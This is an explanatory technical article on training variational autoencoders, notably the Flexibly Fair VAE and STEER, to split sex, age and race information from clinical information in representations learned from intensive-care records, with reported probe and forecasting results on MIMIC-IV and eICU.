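# Separating Sensitive Attributes from Clinical Information in Learned Patient Representations

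## What patient representations reveal, and why one would split them

An electronic health record is a hospital's digital file of a patient's history, including diagnoses, treatments, laboratory results and outcomes, most of them timestamped. Researchers train machine learning models on these records to predict outcomes such as whether a patient in intensive care will survive. The model first turns the record into a representation, a list of numbers that it uses to make predictions. Although the list has no entry for the patient's sex or race, a second model can often infer both from it, along with the patient's rough age, even if the first model's inputs left them out. One proposed remedy is to train a model to put the sensitive information into one part of the representation and the clinical information into another, and then discard the sensitive part.

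Here x is a patient's record, y is a clinical outcome such as death in hospital, and a is a sensitive attribute, meaning a characteristic such as sex, age or self-reported race that the model's user wants to keep out of the representation.

### Autoencoders and variational autoencoders

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each turning the previous layer's numbers into new ones. The numbers in a late layer, shortly before the forecast, serve as a representation that training has shaped to help predict y. An autoencoder learns its representation without an outcome to forecast. It consists of two networks trained together. The encoder turns x into a list of numbers, called latents, and the decoder rebuilds x from the latents alone. Training lowers the reconstruction error, so the latents come to hold the information most useful for rebuilding x. The set of all possible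 lists of latents is the latent space.

A variational autoencoder replaces the single point that the encoder gives for each record with a small cloud. For every latent the encoder outputs a mean and a variance, and the decoder has to rebuild x from a random draw out of the bell curve that those two numbers define. A second term in the training objective pulls all these curves toward a fixed reference distribution, the prior, usually a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 for each latent. Write (z, b) for the full list of latents, with the two letters naming two blocks of it. For each record, training then maximises

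E[ log p(x | z, b) ] − KL[ q(z, b | x) ‖ p(z, b) ]

Here q(z, b | x) is the encoder's distribution over latents for this record, p(z, b) is the prior, and p(x | z, b) is the probability the decoder gives to the true record after one draw of latents. E averages over many draws. The first term measures reconstruction and rises as the decoder gets closer to x. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another by averaging the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities over draws from the first. It is zero only when the distributions are identical.

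For a single latent with mean μ and variance σ², the divergence from the standard prior is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²). A latent that ignores the record, with mean 0 and variance 1 for every patient, has zero divergence. One with mean 2 and variance 0.25 has a divergence of about 2.3, so it improves the objective only if it raises the reconstruction term by more than that. Statisticians call the full objective, the reconstruction term minus the divergence, the evidence lower bound (ELBO) because it can never exceed log p(x), the log probability the model assigns to the record.

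The attribute a does not appear in this objective. If a patient's sex helps the decoder reconstruct the laboratory values, training will encode sex in the latents, and nothing in the objective keeps it separate from other information.

### Measuring what a representation reveals

To find out what a representation holds, researchers freeze it and train a small model, called a probe, to predict something from it. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Suppose the probe gives each patient a score for being male. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen man scores higher than a randomly chosen woman, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It depends only on how the probe ranks patients, not on the cutoff between "male" and "female".

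Two ideas from probability underlie the AUC. The attribute a and a representation z are statistically independent when knowing one does not change the probability distribution of the other, meaning p(a, z) = p(a) p(z) for every pair of values. Mutual information measures how far they are from independence. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p(a, z) and p(a) p(z), and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. For an attribute with two equally common values, it cannot exceed one bit.

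In principle, a representation computed from a patient's record x cannot contain more information about a sensitive attribute a, such as sex, than x does, though it may make that information easier for a small probe to use. A probe's score on the raw record is therefore the natural baseline for its score on the representation. The divergence term in the autoencoder's objective, averaged over patients, sets an upper limit on the mutual information between the record and the latents. This limit applies to all information, so it restricts information about a heart condition as readily as information about race.

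### Two databases and two forecasting tasks

Most of the evidence on health records comes from intensive care, where monitors and staff record patients' condition around the clock and two large databases are open to approved researchers. MIMIC-IV holds records from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its version 3.1, which *Chain-of-Influence* (2025) uses, contains 94,458 intensive-care stays by 65,366 patients. The eICU Collaborative Research Database covers a shorter period but far more hospitals, with 200,859 admissions to 335 units in 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015 (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, *Bias in vital signs?*, 2025). Both databases meet the American legal standard for de-identified data, which requires hospitals to remove 18 identifiers, such as names, addresses and telephone numbers, but not sex or race.

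Two forecasting tasks recur. In 48-hour in-hospital mortality prediction, the model uses data from the first 48 hours of a stay to forecast whether the patient will die in hospital. In the other task, the model forecasts a series of hourly SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) scores. Intensive-care doctors use this score, which ranges from 0 to 24, to track how badly a patient's organs are failing.

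Learned patient representations work well for clinical prediction. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026), a mortality predictor that used the representations of a large model pretrained on health records reached an AUC of 0.914 on MIMIC-IV at 48 hours, compared with 0.864 for a baseline that ignored the order of the entries in the record. A hospital that abandoned representations to hide its patients' sex would therefore lose accuracy.

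### Predicting sex, age and race from time series

The most systematic test of what such models learn about the patient comes from *Learning and diSentangling patient static information from time-series Electronic hEalth Records (STEER)* (Liao and Voldman, 2024). It used adult stays of between one and ten days, 38,766 from MIMIC-IV and 126,448 from eICU. For each stay, Liao and Voldman extracted 108 time series covering laboratory tests such as creatinine and lactate, vital signs such as heart rate, and interventions. They set aside 18 static variables, which do not change during the stay: sex, age, race and 15 diagnoses, including dementia, diabetes and severe liver disease.

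In the first stage of the experiment, Liao and Voldman trained ordinary clinical models on the time series alone. They used three architectures: an LSTM, which processes the hours in order and carries a memory forward; a temporal convolutional network, which slides filters along the series; and a transformer, which weighs the hours against one another. They trained each architecture on the mortality and SOFA tasks with the full cohort, and on the SOFA task again with about 18,300 stays by patients with sepsis, for nine models in total. For mortality, they left six hours between the end of the 48-hour window and the death to keep signs of dying out of the input. For SOFA, the models forecast 24 hours ahead using only past hours.

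These clinical models performed respectably, with mortality AUCs between 0.879 and 0.890 and a SOFA root mean square error (RMSE) of about 1.5 points on the full cohort and 1.7 on the sepsis patients.

In the second stage, Liao and Voldman extracted the hidden layers of each model and trained a two-layer probe on them for each static variable. All targets were binary. They split age at the median of 67 and, for race, kept only Black and White patients because the other groups were small. As a control, they trained models to predict the same targets from the raw time series. They then ran the clinical models and probes together on eICU without retraining either. The AUCs for the three sensitive attributes are below, with each range running from the lowest to the highest of the nine models.

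| Attribute | Raw time series, MIMIC-IV | Hidden representations, MIMIC-IV | Hidden representations, eICU, no retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.857 | 0.823–0.851 | 0.654–0.729 |
| Age (above or below 67) | 0.876 | 0.845–0.869 | 0.722–0.786 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.833 | 0.767–0.810 | 0.709–0.767 |

On MIMIC-IV, the representations revealed nearly as much as the raw data. The best of them, from the transformer trained to forecast mortality, predicted sex with an AUC 0.006 lower than the raw series did. The models had enough capacity to retain this information, since the LSTM's hidden state holds 512 numbers per hour and the transformer's 256, compared with 108 measurements in the input. The training objective rewarded only accurate forecasts, so it did not reward discarding information. Diagnoses could also be predicted from the representations, with an AUC of 0.941 for severe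 liver disease.

When probes trained on MIMIC-IV were tested on eICU, AUC fell by 0.11 to 0.17 for sex but only 0.04 to 0.07 for race. Some of the sex signal may therefore reflect how one Boston hospital measures and treats its patients, while the race signal seems to be much the same across American units. Even the weakest result, 0.654 for sex, is well above chance. Training on eICU and testing on MIMIC-IV gave similar results, with AUCs between 0.692 and 0.884 across the static variables. The experiment also resembles a realistic privacy breach, because an outsider with labelled records from one hospital could apply a trained probe to another hospital's data.

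Liao and Voldman also tested whether adding the static facts to the input helps, which it should not if the time series already contain them. They fed all 18 static variables into the convolutional SOFA model for sepsis patients, using five combinations of entry points. The RMSE was 1.69 without the variables and 1.69 or 1.70 with them. When they added a penalty on large weights, the weights that handled the static variables shrank by two to seven orders of magnitude. They take this as support for the claim that the series encode the static facts, but it is weaker support than the probes give. The result would look the same if a patient's sex added nothing to a forecast of organ failure once the model has the current measurements, whether or not those measurements reveal sex.

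### Where the signal comes from

Liao and Voldman did not investigate which variables carried the information. For sex, some candidates are obvious, such as blood creatinine, which tends to be higher in men because they tend to have more muscle, which produces it. The candidates for race are less obvious, and Velichkovska and colleagues tested vital signs. They matched 844 Black with 844 White patients from eICU on admission diagnosis, gender, age and severity of illness, and gave standard algorithms only heart rate, respiratory rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. The best algorithm distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.74.

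Much of that came from the pulse oximeter, which estimates oxygen saturation by shining light through the skin. Skin colour affects the reading. The AUC for predicting race was 0.72 with pulse-oximeter values, heart rate and respiratory rate, and fell to 0.60 when oxygen values from an arterial line replaced the pulse-oximeter values. How often staff took measurements predicted race only weakly (0.57). So part of what a model learns about race here is measurement error, and the rest is unexplained. Deleting the pulse-oximeter column would be a poor solution, because oxygen saturation is among the first things a doctor or a mortality model needs.

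### Results from other models

Earlier in the same year as Liao and Voldman's study, Thakur, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion with a simpler probe. In *Data encoding for healthcare data democratization and information leakage prevention*, they trained five kinds of network on each of three databases. The networks forecast mortality from the first 48 hours of a stay on MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV, and on a public set of 8,000 stays from the PhysioNet 2012 challenge. On eICU, they forecast acute respiratory failure from the first 12 hours. The probe was a single linear layer on the last hidden layer, so it could only add up that layer's values with fixed weights. It recovered the patient's gender from every kind of network on all three databases.

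The same sort of probe also recovered 25 disorders from the MIMIC-III mortality models, with an average AUC of about 0.7, roughly matching models trained specifically to predict those disorders. Some of the disorders, such as chronic kidney disease, had almost no association with death in that cohort, so training on a narrow task did not keep the representation narrow. Thakur and colleagues compared their models with the information bottleneck ideal, in which a representation keeps as little mutual information with the input as possible and as much as possible with the output. Ordinary training fell far short of this ideal. Their remedy applies random transformations to the time series before training. On MIMIC-III, the gentler variant reduced the gender probe's performance by about 20 percent and the mortality models' by 3.5 percent.

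Findings on newer and larger models are less consistent. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Can we generate portable representations for clinical time series data using LLMs?*, had a language model write a short clinical summary of 48 hours of intensive care, then used a text-embedding model to turn the summary into a list of numbers. In tests on MIMIC-IV and two other intensive-care cohorts, they found no sign of patients' sex in these numbers, as the probes assigned every test patient to the same sex. They suggest that the summaries mostly describe clinical states and seldom mention sex or age.

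That explanation is incomplete, because the probes collapsed in the same way on all the comparison methods, including a plain hourly grid of the measurements. Liao and Voldman had obtained an AUC of 0.857 for sex from the raw MIMIC-IV series. The patients are largely the same, so the difference probably lies in the inputs (60 variables against 108), the probes or the scoring. Ji and colleagues scored the sex probes by recall, precision and F1, which depend on a yes-or-no prediction for each patient. A probe can predict the same sex for everyone and still rank most men above most women, which AUC would detect and those metrics would not. Their result is therefore not good evidence that the sex signal is absent, but it is a reason to be careful about large claims for language-model summaries in either direction.

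*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar puzzle. It tests whether stigmatized diagnoses (infectious diseases, substance abuse and mental illness) can be predicted from a model trained on sequences of medical codes in MIMIC-IV. Probes on the model's representations of a patient's first 10, 20 or 50 codes scored around 0.5, no better than chance. But when the model continued a patient's record from the first 50 codes, with any code directly tied to the condition removed, its continuations predicted the sensitive diagnoses with AUCs between 0.72 and 0.75. The model could evidently infer something about these conditions that the probes did not find. The probes did not test for sex, age or race.

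### Privacy and fairness

One reason to remove the sensitive attribute is privacy. A hospital might share representations where it would never share records, and Liao and Voldman warn that recoverable attributes make patients easier to re-identify, especially those in rare groups. The other reason is fairness. A later model that uses the representation can base its decisions on race or sex even if nobody supplied either, and so carry old disparities into new decisions.

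Both motives for splitting a representation concern a risk that may not materialize. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) found that how strongly chest X-ray models encoded a patient's demographics did not predict that patient's vulnerability. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* found that sex could be read out with an AUC of 0.942 but contributed almost nothing to the predicted findings.

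Liao and Voldman responded by building a variational autoencoder with two blocks of latents, sensitive (b) and non-sensitive (z). Users drop b, or overwrite it with noise, and make the clinical prediction from z. Labels for sex, age or race are needed only during training, so a hospital could apply the trained model to patients whose race it had never recorded.

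## How a variational autoencoder is trained to make the split

An ordinary variational autoencoder stores a patient's sex in whichever latents help it rebuild the record. Researchers add terms to the training objective to collect that information in one block, b, and leave the rest of the record in z. Computing these terms requires the recorded sex of the patients in the training set. Much of the early work on this problem tried to do without such labels.

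### Why the split needs labels

Early work aimed at disentangled representations, in which each latent varies with one underlying factor of the data and not with the others. For a set of images, one latent might encode an object's position and another its size. If a model separated the factors in patient records this way on its own, one latent would encode sex, and a hospital could delete that latent.

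Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee this from the data alone. A small example shows the reason. Suppose that two independent factors, severity of illness u₁ and muscle mass u₂, each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and that a model has one latent for each. Now mix them into two new latents:

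v₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and v₂ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2

The new latents are also independent and follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1, so they match the prior equally well. A decoder that first undoes the mixing will rebuild every record exactly as before. Both models therefore give every record the same probability, and a training method that uses only x has no basis for choosing between them. But deleting u₂ from the first model removes muscle mass and keeps severity, while deleting v₂ from the second leaves a latent that is half severity and half muscle mass.

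The theorem applies to any set of two or more independent latents. They can be mixed in infinitely many ways that make every new latent depend on every old one but leave the overall distribution unchanged. This holds even for distributions that a simple rotation would change, such as uniform ones. An inductive bias, meaning an assumption built into the model or the choice of data, can favour one of these equivalent solutions. The theorem does not rule out that such an assumption works on a particular data set.

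Locatello and colleagues also tested how well the existing assumptions worked in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images whose true factors they knew, using six methods with six strengths of regularisation and 50 random seeds each. The choice of method explained only 37 percent of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59 percent, and the random seed accounted for the rest. No measure available without labels, such as the reconstruction error or the ELBO, reliably identified the good models. So if a hospital trained 50 autoencoders and some happened to isolate sex, it would need to know the patients' sex to find out which ones. An extended version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), also reports that different disentanglement scores do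 not always agree.

Training without labels can still help fairness. *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Abbati and colleagues, 2019) trained predictors on top of 12,600 of these models and tested whether the predictions shifted with a factor that nobody had labelled. The study assumed that this factor and the target were independent, which is the easy case, but the predictions still shifted by as much as 15 to 25 percent on five of the seven data sets, because both factors affect the same input. Creatinine, for example, rises with both kidney disease and muscle mass, so a model that predicts kidney disease from creatinine will flag men more often than women even if the disease is equally common in both. Representations with higher disentanglement scores tended to give fairer predictions, on five of the six scores, which is a reason to use label-free methods when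 nobody has recorded the attribute. When a hospital has recorded it, methods that use the labels are more direct.

Labels help training choose between otherwise equivalent models. If training rewards the model for predicting sex from b, then mixing severity into b makes b a worse predictor of sex, so training favors the unmixed model. The latents inside z can still mix with one another, but this does no harm because users keep z as a whole and do not need to know what each latent means.

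### The objective of the Flexibly Fair VAE

*Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a training objective. Its model is called the Flexibly Fair VAE because the user can decide after training which attributes to remove. Here a is a list of yes-or-no attributes, a₁, a₂ and so on, and b holds one latent bⱼ for each attribute aⱼ. The encoder gives a mean and a variance for every latent in z, as in an ordinary variational autoencoder, but only a single number for each bⱼ. Creager and colleagues also tried making b random and found that it did not help.

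Training maximises

E[ log p(x | z, b) + α log p(a | b) ] − γ KL[ q(z, b) ‖ q(z) ∏ⱼ q(bⱼ) ] − KL[ q(z, b | x) ‖ p(z, b) ]

The first and last parts are the familiar ones, and the parts with weights α and γ are new.

In the reconstruction term, log p(x | z, b), the decoder receives both blocks. It can get any information it needs about the patient's sex from b, so leaving that information out of z does not make reconstruction worse. If the decoder received only z, this term would encourage the encoder to include sex in z.

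The predictiveness term, α log p(a | b), trains b to encode the attributes. The model computes the probability that aⱼ is "yes" by applying the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−bⱼ)), to bⱼ, with no other parameters. If bⱼ = 2, the probability is 0.88. The log-probability of the true value is then −0.13 when the attribute is "yes" and −2.13 when it is "no", so training moves bⱼ up for patients who have the attribute and down for those who do not. The model predicts each attribute only from its own latent, which ties a₁ to b₁ and a₂ to b₂.

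The term with weight γ is the total correlation, which measures how far groups of latents are from being statistically independent. It compares q(z, b), the distribution of the latents over all patients, with the distribution that would result if z and each bⱼ were independent of one another. The comparison has to pool patients because, for any single record, the encoder already draws z independently of b. But if men's records produce high values of both b and some latent in z, the two are correlated across the cohort, and anyone who sees z can guess b. For two jointly Gaussian latents with correlation ρ, the total correlation is −½ log(1 − ρ²), which is 0 for uncorrelated latents, 0.14 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.83 for 0.9.

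The formula treats z as a single group, so the penalty does not discourage correlations among the latents within z. For example, creatinine and urea tend to rise together in kidney failure, and the model may represent them with correlated latents. The penalty does require the sensitive latents to be independent of one another. This lets a user remove sex and keep age, but the requirement is hard to meet when the attributes themselves are correlated.

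The last term, the divergence from the prior, works as it does in an ordinary variational autoencoder. The prior is a standard normal distribution for z and a uniform distribution for b. Because the uniform prior gives every value of b equal weight, the term in effect acts only on z.

One might hope to manage without the total correlation by giving the divergence from the prior a larger weight, since the prior is itself made of independent latents. An earlier model, the β-VAE, does this. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, showed what goes wrong. Averaged over the data, the divergence splits into two parts:

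average KL[ q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ] = I(x; z) + KL[ q(z) ‖ p(z) ]

Here z stands for all the latents, and I(x; z) is their mutual information with the record x. A larger weight on the divergence pushes the latents toward independence through the second part, but it also makes them lose information about the record through the first. Kim and Mnih's model, FactorVAE, leaves the divergence at its normal weight and adds a separate penalty on total correlation. Creager and colleagues adopted this penalty and changed how the latents are grouped.

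Kim and Mnih warn that low total correlation is necessary but not sufficient for disentanglement. A model whose latents carry no information about the record has a total correlation of exactly zero but is useless, so a low value is a good sign only if the model also reconstructs the record well.

Removing an attribute requires α and γ to work together, because the penalty makes z independent of b, while the user wants z to be independent of a. Independence from b ensures independence from a only if b captures everything the record reveals about a. Suppose that z and b are single, independent latents that each follow a standard bell curve, and that a patient is male whenever z + b is above zero. The total correlation is zero, yet z and b each predict sex correctly 75 percent of the time, and deleting b does not make z any less predictive. The predictiveness term guards against this by drawing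 as much information about a as possible into b. How well it succeeds in a given model has to be measured.

### Estimating total correlation by shuffling

The total correlation is too slow to compute directly at every training step. The pooled distribution q(z, b) is a mixture with one component per record, so evaluating it at a single point requires a pass through the entire data set. Kim and Mnih tried to estimate it from a small batch of records instead and report that this did not work.

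The solution relies on drawing samples, which is easy even where computing probabilities is not. To sample from the pooled distribution, the program picks records at random and encodes them. To sample from the distribution with independent groups, it shuffles a batch of encoded records. In the Flexibly Fair VAE, each bⱼ goes to another randomly chosen patient in the batch, while each patient's z stays whole. The table shows four invented patients with one latent in each block.

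| Patient | z | b | b after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.0 | −1.7 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | −0.8 | −1.7 | −2.1 |
| 4 | −1.1 | −2.1 | 1.5 |

Before shuffling, high values of z go with high values of b. Shuffling keeps the same four numbers in the b column but removes their dependence on z. With a large enough batch, the shuffled rows closely follow the distribution the groups would have if they were independent. The method comes from statistical tests of independence and is still used, for example in *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024).

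A second network, the classifier, then learns to tell real rows from shuffled ones. For each row it outputs D, its estimated probability that the row is real. When real and shuffled rows are equally common, the best possible classifier outputs

D = q(z, b) / ( q(z, b) + q(z) ∏ⱼ q(bⱼ) )

so that D/(1 − D) equals the ratio of the two probabilities. The total correlation is the average logarithm of that ratio over real rows, which gives the estimate

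total correlation ≈ average over real rows of log( D / (1 − D) )

If z and b are independent, shuffling doesn't change their joint distribution, so the best the classifier can do is output 0.5, and the estimate is log 1 = 0. If the classifier outputs 0.8 for every real row, the estimate is log 4, or about 1.4.

The two networks train in turns. The classifier is updated to better tell the real rows from the shuffled ones, and then the autoencoder is updated, partly to make them harder to tell apart, because its objective includes the estimate with weight −γ. Creager and colleagues found that one step each, with identical optimiser settings, was enough for stable training. They used batches of 64 images, 300,000 training steps and a classifier with five hidden layers of 1,000 units. Adversarial training over whole images is often unstable. Kim and Mnih attribute the stability here to the small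 number of latents, which lets real and shuffled rows overlap enough for the classifier's output to be useful for training the autoencoder.

The estimate depends on the quality of the classifier. A score near 0.5 may mean that z and b are independent, or that the network was too weak or too slow to detect the dependence. The estimate can also be too high if the classifier overfits to the rows it has seen, as *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) warns. The main alternatives compute an approximate total correlation directly from the batch, but they may unintentionally switch off some latents. A total correlation near zero at the end of training is therefore weak evidence that a representation is clean, and a fresh probe trained on the finished z provides better evidence.

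### Removing the sensitive latents after training

After training, the user keeps the encoder and discards the decoder and the classifier. The encoder converts a new patient's record into z and b, and the user deletes the latents for the attributes that should not influence the next model. To protect a combination, such as Black women over 60, the user deletes the latents for race, sex and age. Instead of deleting latents, the user can overwrite them with random noise, so that a later model that expects a fixed number of inputs can still use the result.

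The method needs the attribute only during training, because the attribute appears in the objective only in log p(a | b), the term that compares the model's prediction with the true value to adjust the encoder. The finished encoder takes x alone. Creager and colleagues consider this a practical advantage, because legal restrictions often make such attributes hard to collect. The training set must still include them, however, and Creager's later thesis, *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023), describes this reliance on demographic labels as an obstacle to using the method in current practice. Developers now often train large models on vast unlabelled datasets, where nobody can supply the attribute for each example.

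Users must also choose between the mean of each latent and a random draw. They commonly take the mean, because it is the encoder's best single value and carries no random noise, but the classifier that enforces independence receives only random draws. Across 12,000 models, Locatello and colleagues found that stronger regularisation made the drawn latents less correlated but, for most methods, made the means more correlated. On photographs of faces, Creager and colleagues found that predictors trained on the means were more accurate than predictors trained on random draws, but much less fair. The noise evidently hides some of the attribute information that remains in z. A hospital that trains with draws and then shares means may therefore share more of this information than the training objective suggests.

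### Results on images and neighbourhood statistics

Creager and colleagues judged their model by how fair and how accurate later predictions were. As a measure of unfairness they used the demographic parity distance, the gap between two groups in the rate of positive predictions:

Δ = | P(ŷ = 1 | a = 1) − P(ŷ = 1 | a = 0) |

Here ŷ is the yes-or-no prediction. The gap is zero whenever the prediction does not depend on a, so any predictor built on a representation independent of a has a gap of zero. For each model, they froze the encoder, removed the relevant latents and trained a small network to predict an outcome not used to train the encoder. They compared the Flexibly Fair VAE with β-VAE and FactorVAE, which use no labels and from which they removed the latent most correlated with the attribute.

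The first data set, DSpritesUnfair, was synthetic. Creager and colleagues made it by sampling unevenly from DSprites, a set of small images of white shapes on a black background in which shape, size, rotation and position vary independently. The uneven sampling made an object's shape correlate with its horizontal position. Position was the outcome, and shape and size were the sensitive attributes. When they removed size, which has no connection with position, every model was accurate and fair. When they removed shape, the Flexibly Fair VAE closed almost the entire gap between the groups with very little loss of accuracy, while no other model reduced the gap by more than about 0.05.

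In the same data, raising α made the attribute easier to predict from its own latent, as intended, and harder to predict from the rest of the representation. This fits the argument that making the rest independent of b helps little until b fully captures the attribute. Raising γ improved the separation when α was 300 or more but worsened it when α was 200 or less, probably because training became unstable. The best results came when γ was a small fraction of α. Because the effect of γ depends on α, the two weights need to be tuned together.

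Communities and Crime, a data set of 120 statistics on each of 1,994 American neighbourhoods, was harder. The outcome was the rate of violent crime, and the sensitive attributes were the percentage of Black residents, the average income of Black residents and the percentage of residents who did not speak English well. These attributes are correlated, so requiring the sensitive latents to be mutually independent conflicts with requiring each of them to match its attribute. The Flexibly Fair VAE was generally more accurate than the other models at a given level of fairness, though not for every combination of attributes.

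The third test used CelebA, which has more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no labels each. The outcome was heavy make-up, and the attributes were chubbiness, eyeglasses and being male. Adversarial training with the shuffling classifier did not scale to this problem, so Creager and colleagues replaced it with a simpler but biased estimate of total correlation. Neither the Flexibly Fair VAE nor β-VAE was consistently better. The Flexibly Fair VAE was more accurate at every level of fairness for men without eyeglasses, but it never found a solution with a small gap for people who were neither chubby nor wearing eyeglasses. Creager and colleagues concluded that no model performed robustly across all subgroups in the real data.

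The method thus worked best where the experimenters had created the correlation between two factors that a computer had drawn separately. In real data the attributes overlap with each other and with the outcome. None of the three tests involved patients or data that unfold over time. Creager also warns in the thesis that a representation that is fair on its training data can become unfair when the population changes, for instance if the group with more favourable outcomes in training later has less favourable ones.

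### STEER's changes for hospital time series

STEER, the model of Liao and Voldman, keeps the structure of the Flexibly Fair VAE and adapts it to intensive-care records. The organ-failure task needs a forecast for every hour, so STEER computes separate latents for each hour, because a single set for the whole stay would not keep the hours distinct. The block z holds several numbers per hour and b holds one, so a 72-hour stay yields 72 values of b, although the patient's sex is the same throughout. To handle sex, age and race together, b holds three numbers per hour. Predicting death in hospital requires only one answer per stay, so for that task the model uses a single z and a single number for b.

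Liao and Voldman also changed how the model predicts a from b. The Flexibly Fair VAE passes each bⱼ through a fixed function, whereas STEER trains a small network. The network can combine values in ways that a fixed function cannot, which suits a block that now contains a whole series, but b no longer directly gives the odds of an attribute.

Liao and Voldman also divide the autoencoder terms by T, the length of the time series in hours. Without this, the reconstruction error adds up over the hours, so a ten-day stay counts ten times as much as a one-day stay and long stays dominate training. In their experiments, the change improved both the organ-failure forecast and the prediction of the attribute from b.

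Their largest departure is to bring the clinical task into the training of the representation. Creager and colleagues train in two stages, first the autoencoder and then, with the encoder frozen, a predictor for whatever outcome the user has in mind. STEER does both at once. It adds a clinical loss, L_clin, for predictions made from z. The loss is the mean squared error for SOFA scores and the cross-entropy, a standard penalty for wrong probabilities, for mortality. The full objective, which training maximises, is

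(β/T) · ( E[ log p(x | z, b) ] − KL[ q(z, b | x) ‖ p(z, b) ] ) + α · E[ log p(a | b) ] − γ · KL[ q(z, b) ‖ q(z) ∏ⱼ q(bⱼ) ] − θ · L_clin

Here β multiplies both the reconstruction term and the divergence from the prior, whereas in a β-VAE it multiplies only the divergence.

| Weight | Value in the main experiments | What raising it does |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.0001 | Makes the latents rebuild the record more faithfully and stay closer to the prior |
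| α | 0.5 | Makes b a better predictor of the attribute; in the runs with three attributes it also made the SOFA forecast worse |
| γ | 0.5 | Pushes z and b toward independence |
| θ | 1, 5 or 10 | Makes z better at the clinical task; from 1 to 5, b became a slightly worse predictor of the attribute |

The entries for α and θ describe what Liao and Voldman observed when they varied those weights. They held β and γ fixed, so the entries for β and γ follow from the formula alone. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because γ is the weight that should keep the attribute out of z.

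Only the ratios between the weights affect the result of training. STEER's α and γ are each 5,000 times the weight on the autoencoder terms, before the division by T, and its θ is at least 10,000 times that weight. On DSpritesUnfair, Creager and colleagues used α up to 1,000 and γ up to 100, with the autoencoder terms at weight 1. The comparison is rough because the terms differ in size between images and hospital records, but rebuilding the record seems to matter much less in STEER, and predicting SOFA scores much more.

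The z of a Flexibly Fair VAE is meant to hold everything about the record except the attribute, so that other people can use it to predict outcomes the developer never considered. STEER's z is built around one outcome the developer chose in advance. A hospital that wanted to predict readmission from a z trained on SOFA scores might find that z lacked the necessary information. The hospital would then have to retrain the model on the new outcome, which would again require the attribute labels.

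In single-stage training, the clinical loss and the total correlation penalty also conflict when the attribute helps predict the outcome, as age helps predict death. The clinical loss pushes information about age into z, the penalty pushes it out, and the ratio of θ to γ determines how much remains. Some later autoencoders avoid this tradeoff by adding a third subspace for the information that the attribute and outcome share.

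## What the split achieved on intensive-care records

Liao and Voldman tested STEER mainly on the MIMIC-IV patients with sepsis. The cohort included stays in which staff suspected an infection and the SOFA score reached 2 at any point. Women made up 42 percent of the cohort, the mean age was 66, and 14 percent of the patients died in hospital. The model used z to forecast the SOFA score 24 hours ahead and b to predict sex, age or race.

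They scored each model on what they call disentanglement, the AUC for predicting the attribute from b, and on utility, the RMSE of the SOFA forecast from z. A high AUC shows that b contains the attribute but not that z lacks it, so neither score measures how much a hospital would still reveal about the attribute by sharing z.

### One attribute at a time

In the first set of runs, b held a single attribute. Liao and Voldman kept the other weights fixed and tried θ, the weight on the clinical loss, at 1, 5 and 10. They then repeated the θ = 5 run with the autoencoder terms divided by T, the length of the stay. The last row of the table gives reference figures from separate models trained directly on the raw time series, one to forecast SOFA and one for each attribute.

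| Setting | Sex: AUC from b | Sex: SOFA error from z | Age: AUC from b | Age: SOFA error from z | Race: AUC from b | Race: SOFA error from z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 | 0.828 | 1.91 | 0.837 | 1.91 | 0.723 | 1.91 |
| θ = 5 | 0.808 | 1.78 | 0.826 | 1.74 | 0.716 | 1.75 |
| θ = 10 | 0.806 | 1.73 | 0.834 | 1.87 | 0.683 | 1.76 |
| θ = 5, divided by T | 0.817 | 1.75 | 0.841 | 1.73 | 0.755 | 1.76 |
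| Direct models | 0.857 | 1.69 | 0.876 | 1.69 | 0.833 | 1.69 |

The run with division by T gave the best overall balance. In that run, b reached 90.6 to 96.0 percent of the reference AUC, while the SOFA error rose by 2.4 to 4.1 percent. The AUC percentages overstate how well b did, because random guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. When only the AUC above 0.5 is counted, b kept 91 percent of the reference for age, 89 percent for sex and 77 percent for race.

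Race was probably harder because the model had fewer examples to learn from. The sepsis cohort has 12,469 stays by White patients but only 1,428 by Black patients. The 95 percent interval for the race AUC, 0.704 to 0.805, is about twice as wide as the one for sex.

The hidden layers of ordinary SOFA models trained on the same cohort predicted the attributes slightly better than b did, although those layers were not trained to hold them. Their AUCs were 0.823 to 0.831 for sex, 0.845 to 0.853 for age and 0.767 to 0.780 for race. The hidden layers have hundreds of numbers per hour and b has one, but b was trained with the attribute labels and its own term in the objective, so it is a little surprising that b did not at least match them. The information missing from b was either lost in the encoding or went into z, and the AUC from b is not enough to tell which.

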